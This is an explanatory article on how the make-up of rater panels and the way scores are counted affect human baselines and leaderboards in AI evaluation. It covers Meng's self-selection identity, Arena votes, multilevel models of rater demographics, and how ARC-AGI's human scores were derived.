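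The 4% is correct for individuals, and anyone who guessed a single rater's verdict from their age would still be wrong 40% of the time. But the other 96% is differences between people of the same age, which largely average out in a big panel. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about judgments of offensive text. Averaging over n people divides the variance from individual quirks by n but leaves the differences between groups unchanged. In the paper's data, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels, so the 4% in the example is not unusually small.

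Small percentages like these neither prove nor rule out a serious bias. If older raters are stricter than younger ones about some texts and more lenient about others, the differences partly cancel in an average over the whole benchmark. The example has only one question, so the differences can't cancel in this way.

Repeating the measurement with the same pool does not reveal the problem either, since two random halves of the 10,000 raters would both give about 54%. The simplest fix is to publish the result for each group. Readers who see 60% for one group and 40% for the other will ask how many younger and older people were on the panel.

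### Meng's identity for people who choose to take part

The bias formula requires a list of groups and each group's share. When people volunteer, they may differ from the target population in ways that nobody recorded, such as their patience or their interest in technology. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that covers every reason for taking part at once:

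error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the number of people in the target population, and n is the number who took part. The standard deviation σ measures how much answers vary across the target population, and is at most 0.5 for a choice between two options. ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, across the target population. It is zero if people who prefer A and people who prefer B are equally likely to take part.

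The derivation takes only a few steps:

1. Give everyone in the population a value R, which is 1 if they took part and 0 if not, and a value G, which is 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B.
2. The participants' average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R.
3. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by the average of R.
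4. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G. The average of R is n ÷ N, which can be called f, and its standard deviation is √(f × (1 − f)).
5. Dividing by f gives √((1 − f) ÷ f), which is the same as √((N − n) ÷ n).

Since this is only algebra, it holds for any sample, random or not.

Suppose the company in the example has a million users and a panel of 10,000 of them. The panel includes 5,400 (1.13%) of the 480,000 users who prefer A and 4,600 (0.88%) of the 520,000 who prefer B. The correlation between preferring A and being on the panel is only 0.012, which most researchers would consider negligible. Because √((N − n) ÷ n) is 9.95 and σ is almost exactly 0.5, the error is still 0.012 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 6 points, the same result as the bias formula gave.

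The identity also gives the effective sample size, here the number of randomly chosen people whose average would have the same mean squared error. It is roughly n ÷ (N − n) ÷ ρ², which again comes to 69.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between taking part and intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. If all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size would have made their combined answers about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng warned that when participation is biased in this way, more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

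*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis on a 60,000-person survey from 2024. The survey's organisers had drawn up a representative list of US adults and matched each person on it with a volunteer who was similar in gender, race and other attributes. Despite this matching, willingness to take part was still correlated with the answer (about −0.003), even after Chooi allowed for who actually voted. California's 4,035 respondents predicted Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as 13 randomly chosen people would, and Wyoming's 88 respondents as accurately as 17. Those two figures include people who didn't vote, which makes the survey look somewhat less accurate than it was.

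Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Meng and Chooi could calculate it only because they later had the election result to compare against. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a critique of the framework, points out that if people misreport their answers, ρ reflects that error as well as self-selection, which makes it hard to interpret. When the right answer is unknown, the identity is most useful for working backwards to find how small a ρ would be enough to change the conclusion.

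### How little self-selection could reorder a leaderboard

Arena (2026), the best-known public voting leaderboard, based its text ranking on 9,241,799 votes as of 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520. On this scale a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so with a 7-point lead Carbon should win about 51% of the votes in which people choose between the two. One percentage point of bias could therefore account for the whole lead.

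The published margins of error are about as narrow as the lead. In September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, listed the second-placed model with a rating of 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099 votes. Four rating points correspond to about 0.6 percentage points in the win rate. This margin accounts for chance but not for any bias from who chooses to vote.

Suppose, generously, that those 72,099 votes came from 72,099 different people, and that the target population is 100 million chatbot users, half of whom like the model. Then √((N − n) ÷ n) is 37.2 and σ is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.0005 would cause an error of one percentage point. That correlation would arise if people who like the model were only 4% more likely to vote than people who don't.

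A correlation of 0.003, the size that Chooi found, would cause an error of 5.6 points. The model's supporters would then be 25% more likely to vote, and the 72,099 votes would be about as accurate as a random sample of 80 people. The error would equal 39 rating points, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place in Arena's November ranking. Nobody has shown that Arena's voters are this unrepresentative, and people may have different reasons for avoiding an election survey and for trying out chatbots. But a margin of ± 4 assumes that the correlation is practically zero, which is also unproven.

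The mix appears to matter. About a third of the votes in the November ranking (3,086,586) fall into Arena's Software & IT Services category. Within that category, the top two models are one point apart, compared with seven in the overall ranking. A population that asked fewer questions about software might well produce a different gap.

Some people also vote much more than others. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes from 2023 and 2024, when the site was called Chatbot Arena. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions never changed. The paper identified voters by network address, so an office may count as one voter and someone with a phone and a laptop as two. Votes are much less concentrated on Scale AI's leaderboard, where people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the total. This increases the effective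 number of people but doesn't change the age mix.

By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its rankings. More votes will narrow the margins of error, but they will reduce the bias only if they come from the kinds of people who were missing before. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's leaderboard, presents its results more cautiously. It warns that self-selection and the make-up of the user population influence the votes, and that positions are only indicative.

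### When the error cancels

Some mismatches distort scores without affecting the comparison between models. Suppose that, marking out of ten, younger raters are strict and give A 7 and B 6, while older raters give A 8 and B 7. The averages are 7.3 and 6.3 in the 70/30 panel, and would be 7.6 and 6.6 with the users' 40/60 mix. The panel's averages are both 0.3 too low, but A leads by one mark either way. The same people judged both models, so their strictness lowers both averages equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

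The votes that Chen and colleagues studied show this happening over time. Voters on Chatbot Arena could also say that both answers were bad. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes saying so rose by 1.91 percentage points a month between January and August 2024. Over the same months, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Voters had become harsher on both models alike. The cancellation was less complete in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by several points, though there were few votes and models then.

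So a company shouldn't compare model A's marks from one panel with model B's marks from another. If it has to, it can show both panels the same reference answers and subtract the difference in how the panels marked them. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by estimating the monthly drift from other models' votes and removing it from each model's own. This cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

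A performance baseline is more vulnerable to a mismatch because the model's score doesn't depend on who the participants were. Any error in the human score therefore changes the gap between human and model by the same amount. If a mismatch raises the human score by 6 points, a model that truly beats people by 4 points will seem to lose by 2. The error doesn't change how two models rank when both are compared with the same human score.

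The bias does not cancel when groups prefer different kinds of answers. Suppose A writes long answers with headings and bullet points, and B writes short plain ones. Younger raters give A 7 and B 6, but older raters prefer brevity and give A 7 and B 8. A wins by 0.4 marks in the panel, but B would win by 0.2 marks among the users. For a comparison, each group's mean in the bias formula is its mark for A minus its mark for B, which here is +1 for younger raters and −1 for older ones.

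Leaderboard voters do have strong preferences of this kind. On Scale AI's site, an answer 2,000 tokens (short chunks of text) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Operators can estimate how much each feature of style adds to an answer's chance of winning and remove that effect from the ratings, which is called style control. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, applied this method and found that length mattered most. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for emotional tone and emoji, and the order changed again.

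Style control estimates how models would rank if style had no effect on voters, but a company needs to know how they rank for its own users, who have tastes in style too. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that length may be correlated with quality, for instance when a longer answer explains its reasoning, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect of quality along with that of style. If a company's users like long answers exactly as much as the voters do, the raw ranking already reflects their taste, and style control would make it less accurate. If they like long answers only half as much, the best ranking for them lies between the raw and controlled ones.

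## Testing whether raters' attributes change their judgments

A mismatch between raters and intended users causes an error only if the groups judge the task differently, so anyone who runs a judgment baseline should test for that difference. The test requires several raters per item, a record of the rater attributes that might matter, and a statistical model that separates differences between groups from differences between individuals.

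### Setting up the test

The usual choice is a multilevel model, a regression that estimates variation between raters, between items and between groups at the same time. Suppose raters score comments from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive), and a researcher wants to know whether people over 60 score them differently. The model treats the score that rater j gives to comment i as a sum:

score = μ + uᵢ + vⱼ + β × xⱼ + γᵢ × xⱼ + εᵢⱼ

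- μ is the average score among raters aged 60 or under.
- uᵢ is the item term, which is how much more offensive than average people find comment i.
- vⱼ is the rater term, which is how strict rater j is compared with others in the same age group.
- xⱼ is the attribute, here 1 if the rater is over 60 and 0 if not.
- β is the main effect of the attribute, the average difference between the age groups over all comments.
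- γᵢ is the attribute-by-item interaction, which is how far the difference on comment i departs from that average.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever remains, such as a passing mood or a slip of the mouse.

Suppose the average rating is 2.0 and a nasty comment adds 1.5. The rater is lenient, which subtracts 0.4. Being over 60 adds 0.2, plus another 0.3 on this comment because it contains a slur. The model predicts 3.6, so if the rater gives a 4, ε is 0.4.

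A large β shifts the average over the whole benchmark. The γ terms average to zero, but they can change the result on single items, which matters if the raters' majority vote sets each item's correct label. In the statistics language R, the model is: `score ~ over60 + (1 | rater) + (1 + over60 | item)`.

The model works best when every group judges the same items. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had every rater judge the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, so no group could seem stricter just because it saw worse conversations. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four racial or ethnic categories. After they removed 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, the numbers were less even, with 49 raters from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older.

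When raters see different items, chance differences in who rates which item can look like effects of the raters' attributes. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language. In one, Hindu raters seemed to find texts with a lot of slang and misspellings less hateful. They found that these texts happened to have more Hindu raters, who tended to rate those particular texts as not hateful. Assigning items at random within each group makes such coincidences less likely.

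An automatic quality filter that removes raters who disagree with the others unusually often could remove people whose group sees things differently. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) treated such disagreement as one warning sign when they analysed the DICES ratings, but they checked each suspected rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone. They excluded 31 raters as unreliable.

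### Fifty labels from one person

The rater term is easy to leave out, but without it, chance differences between a few people can look like differences between groups. Suppose ten people over 60 judge 50 comments each, and two of them are very strict. A regression without a rater term treats the 100 high scores from those two as 100 separate pieces of evidence that older people are strict, even though another ten people over 60 might include nobody like them.

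The damage depends on m, the number of labels per rater, and r, the correlation between two labels from the same rater after allowing for differences between items. For comparing groups of raters, the labels carry about as much information as this number of labels from different people:

effective number of labels = number of labels ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset with four language tasks. For the offensiveness task, 262 people on Prolific, chosen to match the US population in sex, age and race, gave 13,036 labels to 1,500 Reddit comments, or about 50 labels per person. If r is 0.2, the divisor is 10.75, and the labels carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

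Asking the same 262 people for more labels would hardly help, because the effective number could not exceed 262 ÷ 0.2, or 1,310, however many labels each person gave. Collecting the same 13,000 labels from about 1,300 people, ten each, would raise the effective number to about 4,700. The DICES raters gave 350 ratings each, so at the same r their 36,400 ratings have an effective number of only about 510, less than half that of POPQUORN's much smaller set.

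Pei and Jurgens included an item term but no rater term. They found that Black raters scored the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, and that people over 60 gave higher scores than middle-aged people. They found no difference between men and women. Maurer and colleagues reproduced the analysis and then added a rater term. The table compares a few of the results, with differences given in points on the five-point scale. The p column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same.

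| Raters | Compared with | Difference | Standard error without rater term | Standard error with rater term | p without | p with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 | under 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 | under 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Aged 25–29 | Over 65 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | under 0.001 | 0.06 |
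| Aged 60–64 | Over 65 | +0.19 | 0.05 | 0.18 | under 0.001 | 0.29 |

When Maurer and colleagues added the rater term, the differences barely changed, but the standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6 and no result remained significant. That growth implies an r of about 0.24, so the assumed 0.2 was slightly too low.

These results don't show that the groups judge alike. The 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian raters runs from −0.13 to +0.50, which includes both zero and differences more than twice as large as the estimate. A researcher would need almost six times as many raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19. Pei and Jurgens were too confident in their finding, but it may still be right.

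Some of their other results look more reliable. In a separate task, 506 people rated the politeness of emails, again about 50 each. Those with a college degree scored the same emails about 0.15 points lower than those who had only finished high school, a difference 9.4 standard errors from zero. If the standard errors in this task also need to be 3.6 times larger, the difference is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is still significant.

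Having too few raters from a group can also lower the correlation between that group's scores and other scores. Pei and Jurgens compared their raters' scores with the comments' original scores from an earlier dataset, Ruddit. White raters' average scores correlated at 0.66 with the originals, compared with only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original raters were probably mostly White. But each comment had fewer than nine raters. In a sample that mirrors the US population, perhaps six of them would be White and one Black, and one person's score is much noisier than an average of six. Given how little the raters agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29), the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about who rated the original comments.

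Researchers still leave out the rater term, which accounts for similarity among one person's judgments. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 Mechanical Turk workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election and tested whether the workers' backgrounds were related to their labels. Most links were weak, between 0.06 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The strongest, at 0.27, was between political ideology and labeling a post as speculation. The tests treated about 3,000 judgments as independent, although each worker had made about 88 of them. With a correlation (r) of 0.2 between judgments by the same worker, they carry about as much information as 160 independent judgments. After a rough correction for this, the link between ideology and speculation would still be statistically significant, but the one between ideology and hate speech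 would not. Only three of the workers were Republicans, and only one was "very conservative".

### Differences on particular texts

Early studies already suggested that judgments depend as much on the text as on the rater. *Annotators with Attitudes* (preprint, 2021) used anti-Black posts, vulgar posts, and posts written in African American English. It found that conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Because these effects run in opposite directions, an average over both kinds of post could hide them completely.

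Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Only 23 Black and 25 White raters judged the conversation, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 60 points. Homan and colleagues also chose this example from hundreds of conversations, and a few gaps this wide would probably occur by chance. Still, the history of lynching makes a real difference between Black and White raters much more plausible here than in a conversation about football.

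Across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race alone, but strong effects of race and gender combined. The odds that East Asian women rated a conversation as unsafe were about half those of White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to rate one as unsafe. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. According to its results section, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to its discussion, younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

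Combining attributes quickly produces very small groups. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were about three times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71 times. The result is too uncertain to support a conclusion about Indigenous people, but it is a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters.

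Maurer and colleagues searched much more widely for such effects, combining up to 19 rater attributes with more than 300 features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words. They used a statistical method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. No main effect of a rater attribute remained in POPQUORN or in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which had 1,385 raters after filtering. The Measuring Hate Speech result is stronger evidence. With about 13 labels per rater, that corpus is equivalent to about 5,300 independent labels at an r of 0.2, so a large average difference between groups such as men and women would probably have been visible. The method could still have shrunk a small difference to zero, because it is designed to find the strongest of several hundred effects, not to rule out weak ones.

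Some interactions did remain. In POPQUORN, older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words. In the hate speech corpus, the effect of age depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings and older liberals gave higher ones, so a test of age alone would average the two and find little.

Interactions are statistically easier to detect than main effects. Measuring the main effect β requires comparing different people, and differences in their strictness add noise. To measure how age changes the reaction to hateful words, a researcher can compare each person's scores for texts with and without such words, which cancels out that person's strictness. The result therefore doesn't prove that interactions are larger than main effects.

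The interactions may also be less certain than they look. Some people react more strongly to slurs than others of the same age, and the model in *Who and What?* has no term for this. Leaving it out could create false interactions, just as leaving out the rater term creates false main effects. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that they omitted such terms because fitting them would have been computationally infeasible. Even without them, fitting the models took 58 days of computing time.

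*D3CODE* (2024) collected judgments of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries and argued that moral values, as well as culture, shape what people find offensive. To check whether their findings repeat, Maurer and colleagues split these raters at random into two halves with a similar make-up and analysed each separately. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. The only main effect of a rater attribute to do so was that of a moral value, how much a person cares about protecting vulnerable people from harm. Since half of the effects may not reappear even in a second panel from the same pool, a researcher should be wary of building a recruitment plan around an interaction found in only one dataset.

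### How much disagreement attributes explain

Wang and colleagues found that the most any single attribute explained of the variation among people judging the same text was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. They also found that two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while raters overall agreed 63% to 71% of the time.

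Both figures correspond to noticeable differences between groups, despite being small. As in the earlier example with two age groups, the gap in agreement is the square of the difference in how often groups give a label. A gap of 0.031 implies that two groups typically differ by about 18 percentage points in how often they call the same text offensive. This was the largest of several gaps, so chance has probably exaggerated it. By a similar calculation, 6.2% of the variation means that a typical group is about 10 percentage points from the overall average on a given text.

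If a panel had 20 percentage points too many people from one group and 20 too few from another, an 18-point difference between the two groups would shift the result for that text by 3.6 points. Such errors may partly cancel over a whole benchmark.

The same percentages can be used to estimate how many raters it takes to see a group difference on a single text. When an attribute explains 6.2% of the variation, leaving 93.8% to everything else, the average of 15 raters from one group contains about as much personal noise as group effect (93.8 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 15). Reaching that point takes 37 raters per group at 2.6% and 58 at 1.7%. POPQUORN has fewer than nine raters per comment in total, too few to identify which individual comments divide people by race or age.

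Individual raters also answer inconsistently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, cites a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters did so about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the datasets Wang and colleagues used were similar, two answers from one person would agree about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than answers from two different people. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters would then have nothing to do with who they are, and 3.1 points would be a fair part of the rest.

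Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that demographics accounted for about 8% of the variance in labels for sexist tweets, and that the tweets' content mattered most. Their figure combines several attributes, so it is larger than a figure for one attribute would be. It is also a share of all variance, including the differences between harmless and blatantly sexist tweets, so it is smaller than a share of the disagreement about each tweet would be.

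In Homan and colleagues' model, four rater attributes and the round of data collection together explained 28% of the variation. This is far above the 1.7% from Wang and colleagues, partly because the rounds used different conversations and had the largest effect. When the model already had terms for each rater and each conversation, adding the attributes and the round only raised the share from 58.8% to 60.4%. The increase was small because the rater terms, which reflect differences such as how strict each rater is, had already captured most of what the attributes could explain.

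### Are demographics only weak proxies?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such results. One side considers demographics a poor substitute for what drives judgments, such as attitudes, values and experience. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) warn against that fallacy, which is to infer an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Even if White raters are on average more likely to call African American English toxic, a particular White rater may not be.

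Researchers tested whether knowing a rater's demographic group helps predict their judgments by training language models to predict how 5,002 individual people would label the toxicity of comments. One version had a separate component for each rater. A second added a component for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, and a third did the same but assigned people to groups at random. All three versions scored about 62 out of 100 for women, and the real groups did not help significantly more than the random ones for women or any other group.

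Other researchers argue that demographic effects should be tested on group averages rather than individual predictions, because averaging removes personal noise but not group differences. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, demographic information hardly improved predictions for individuals but clearly improved predictions of group and population averages.

These positions are compatible. Orlikowski and colleagues gave their models about 22 labels from each person. The models learned each rater's habits from these labels, so group membership added little, as in Homan and colleagues' analysis. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study averages and that their results do not refute the usefulness of demographics.

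A human baseline is nearly always an average, so the argument from averaging is more relevant to whether a panel's make-up matters. It is a reason to compare the groups' averages even when an attribute explains only 2% of the variation, but not to assume without testing that age, gender or race matters for a new task.

The argument about proxies matters more for the correction. Suppose 30% of conservatives and 60% of liberals call a set of posts toxic. Half of a product's users are older, and 60% of the older users and 40% of the younger ones are conservative, so 45% of all users would call the posts toxic. Only a quarter of the panel's raters are older, and 40% of the older raters and 20% of the younger ones are conservative, so the panel's figure is 52.5%. Reweighting the panel to match the users' ages lowers this only to 51%, because age weakly predicts politics and the panel has too few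 conservatives in both age groups. Reweighting it to match the users' politics instead gives the correct figure of 45%.

If a test shows that an attitude affects raters' judgments, researchers should recruit or correct for that attitude directly. If only demographic figures are available for the target population, researchers can still use them, but the correction will probably be partial.

### Where to expect larger differences

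Judgments of offence and safety give the clearest evidence of differences between groups, especially when a text concerns one of the groups. Goyal and colleagues (2022), cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that people from some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to find attacks on their own group more toxic. Judgments of political content and anything that depends on local culture may also differ between groups. Researchers can't tell from a panel in one country how far its judgments are specific to that country.

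Taste in style also varies between raters. The politeness ratings suggest this, and the age differences in HUMAINE's model rankings show it more directly. Politeness depends on convention, so an email that seems fine to one reader can seem curt to another. These differences matter particularly for chatbots, because two equally accurate models may differ mainly in tone.

Differences are smaller or less consistent on tasks with less social content. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographics do not consistently explain disagreement about word similarity, sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another. Their source, Biester and colleagues (2022), compared men and women, so other attributes could still matter. For instance, a rater's first language could easily affect whether they notice that one sentence implies another.

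For tasks with a right answer, a difference between groups usually reflects skill. In POPQUORN's reading task, people with graduate degrees scored six points higher out of 100 than those who had finished only high school. Such a gap raises the question of which group's skill the baseline should measure, rather than whose opinion it should represent.

### Attitudes, language and expertise

A researcher can put attitudes, language and expertise into the model in the same way as age, but each needs some care.

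The useful attitudes are general ones, such as political ideology or how serious a problem someone considers online abuse. In the largest dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, only two attributes had a main effect in all three samples they drew: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater thought a website should remove it. These answers predict toxicity ratings well, but they are almost the same judgment as the rating itself. Nobody could use them to recruit a panel, and no survey measures how the target population would answer.

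The timing of the questions may also affect the answers. Aroyo and colleagues, like Pei and Jurgens, asked for demographic details after the task, and more than 95% of Pei and Jurgens's participants answered. Asking afterward works well for age or education, but someone who has just read 50 insulting comments may answer a question about free speech differently than they would have beforehand. It therefore seems safer to ask about attitudes in a separate session.

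"Fluent in English" is often too broad a description of a rater's language background. The findings on African American English show that familiarity with a dialect can matter, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. A rater who has never heard a phrase in ordinary use may mistake a joke between friends for a threat. Researchers should record raters' first language and the varieties they use or hear regularly, and test whether these interact with the language of each text.

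Expertise differs from the other attributes because when experts disagree with other raters, the experts may be right. Pharmacists may reject an answer that other raters like because it gives a dangerous dose, rather than because their tastes differ. When experts and lay raters clearly differ, it is better to keep them as separate strata and choose which result to use based on the claim being made. The record should also describe raters' relevant experience, such as years spent dispensing medicines.

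Researchers should choose in advance a few attributes to record and test, because if they tested 20 that had no effect, they should still expect one to reach p = 0.05 by chance. They should also decide how large a difference would change their conclusion. Suppose model A leads by 3 points and the panel has 15 points too many younger people and 15 points too few older ones. The lead would disappear if younger people preferred A by 20 points more than older people did, since 0.15 × 20 = 3. If the 95% interval for that difference runs from −2 to 12 points, the difference isn't significant and the mismatch probably doesn't explain the lead. If the interval runs from −5 to 30, the difference still isn't significant, but the interval includes 20, so the panel is too small to show that age doesn't matter.

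## Scoring people on the benchmark's own tasks: whose performance counts as human

When a benchmark has an answer key, differences between people's scores in the human baseline reflect skill and effort rather than opinion. Scores depend on education, expertise, language, motivation and practice with similar tasks. The published "human score" also depends on how researchers combine individual results into one number, which can affect the score more than changing the participants would.

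People have scored anywhere from about 50% to 100% on ARC-AGI, the puzzle series that François Chollet started in 2019, which makes it a good case to study. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

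### Two hand-picked people and 1,729 crowdworkers

Two hand-picked people tried the 100 tasks in the first version's private set. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, lists 98% as the human score for this version.

Crowdworkers do much worse. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people on Mechanical Turk to try the first version's public tasks. The 783 who worked on the training set solved 76.2% of their tasks on average, and the 946 who worked on the harder evaluation set solved 64.2%. On the evaluation set, each person got five random tasks and three attempts at each, and about ten people tried each task.

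The same people's results on the evaluation set can give very different human scores:

| How to count | Human score |
|---|---|
| First attempt only | 47.8% |
| Up to two attempts | 60.2% |
| Up to three attempts | 64.2% |
| Three attempts, with dropouts' missing tasks as failures | 55.9% |
| Three attempts, with dropouts' missing tasks as successes | 68.9% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 98.8% |

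The 98.8% figure is the share of tasks that at least one crowdworker solved. It isn't any individual's score, since nobody tried more than five of the 400 tasks. The figure is high because a task counts as solved if just one of the people who try it succeeds. If ten people each have a 50% chance of solving a task, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them will, and a 98.9% chance that at least two will. Even if each person's chance is only 30%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will solve it.

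### How the second version got its 100%

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize paid 407 people to solve tasks in person, mostly in San Diego, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Nine or ten people tried each task on average, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that two or more of them had solved, at least in part, within two attempts. ARC Prize lists the human panel at 100% on its leaderboard.

Any panel would get 100% under this rule, because ARC Prize left out the tasks that would have lowered the panel's score. The average participant's result is more informative. On the semi-private set, the hidden tasks that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people given each task solved it, so the average person solved at most 53%.

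The leaderboard shows a human score of 98% for the first version and 100% for the second. The 98% is one talented person's score, and the 100% reflects how ARC Prize chose the second version's tasks, so the difference doesn't show that people found the second version slightly easier.

### Visitors to a testing centre in San Francisco

The third version consists of small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March with the claim "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

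The humans were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 of them, while the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts 486. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, but ARC Prize did not control the mix, so it is unclear which population they represent. They had one attempt at each environment and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved.

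ARC Prize calls every environment solvable by humans because at least two people completed all its levels, but a typical participant often didn't. In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public environments, only 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with every level complete. Excluding one environment that accounts for 54 of the plays raises the share to 45%. All ten people who tried the easiest environment finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. If one person in seven can finish the hardest environment, a new panel of ten would have only a 43% chance of including the two or more finishers that ARC Prize requires.

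These are also the easier environments. Models get their official scores on private environments, which ARC Prize describes as significantly more difficult, so people probably finish fewer of them.

However, the 42% is not directly comparable with a model's score, because models get credit for environments they only partly finish. Each level is weighted by its number, so a player who completes the first eight of nine levels can score up to 36/45, or 80%. For five of the public environments, ARC Prize lists how many levels each of the ten players completed. By this rule, the average player could have scored at most 67% on those five, even with no wasted moves.

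### From the second-best player to the median

ARC-AGI-3 also rewards efficiency. For each level that a model completes, its score is:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. A model that needs fewer actions than the baseline can get slightly more than 100%, which helps make up for a poor result on another level.

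ARC Prize originally set the baseline at the second-best player's action count on each level. It switched to the median player after finding that a lucky early choice could give one player a count that others couldn't match however well they played. If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 70 actions, the switch raises the baseline from 24 to 30, and a model that takes 40 actions sees its score rise from 36% to 56%.

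ARC Prize reported that this switch and a higher cap on level scores together added only about half a percentage point to overall scores. But the best models completed very little of the benchmark that spring, and a model that finishes most levels could gain much more.

The switch also makes no difference when only two or three people finish a level, because ARC Prize's version of the median is still the second-best player. This happened on the last level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public environments.

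The median for each level excludes people who didn't finish it. If four out of ten finish, the typical player has failed, but the baseline is the third-best player's result. A model that beats "the median human" on ARC-AGI-3 has therefore beaten the median successful player, and successful players are a more capable group than the visitors as a whole.

### Which of these people the latest models have passed

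*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry written notes from move to move, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels.

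Newer models have scored higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard software. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%. This is below the 100% that ARC Prize gives for humans, but the average visitor could have scored at most 67% on five of the easier environments. Whether models without the adapter have passed people therefore depends on which human score is used.

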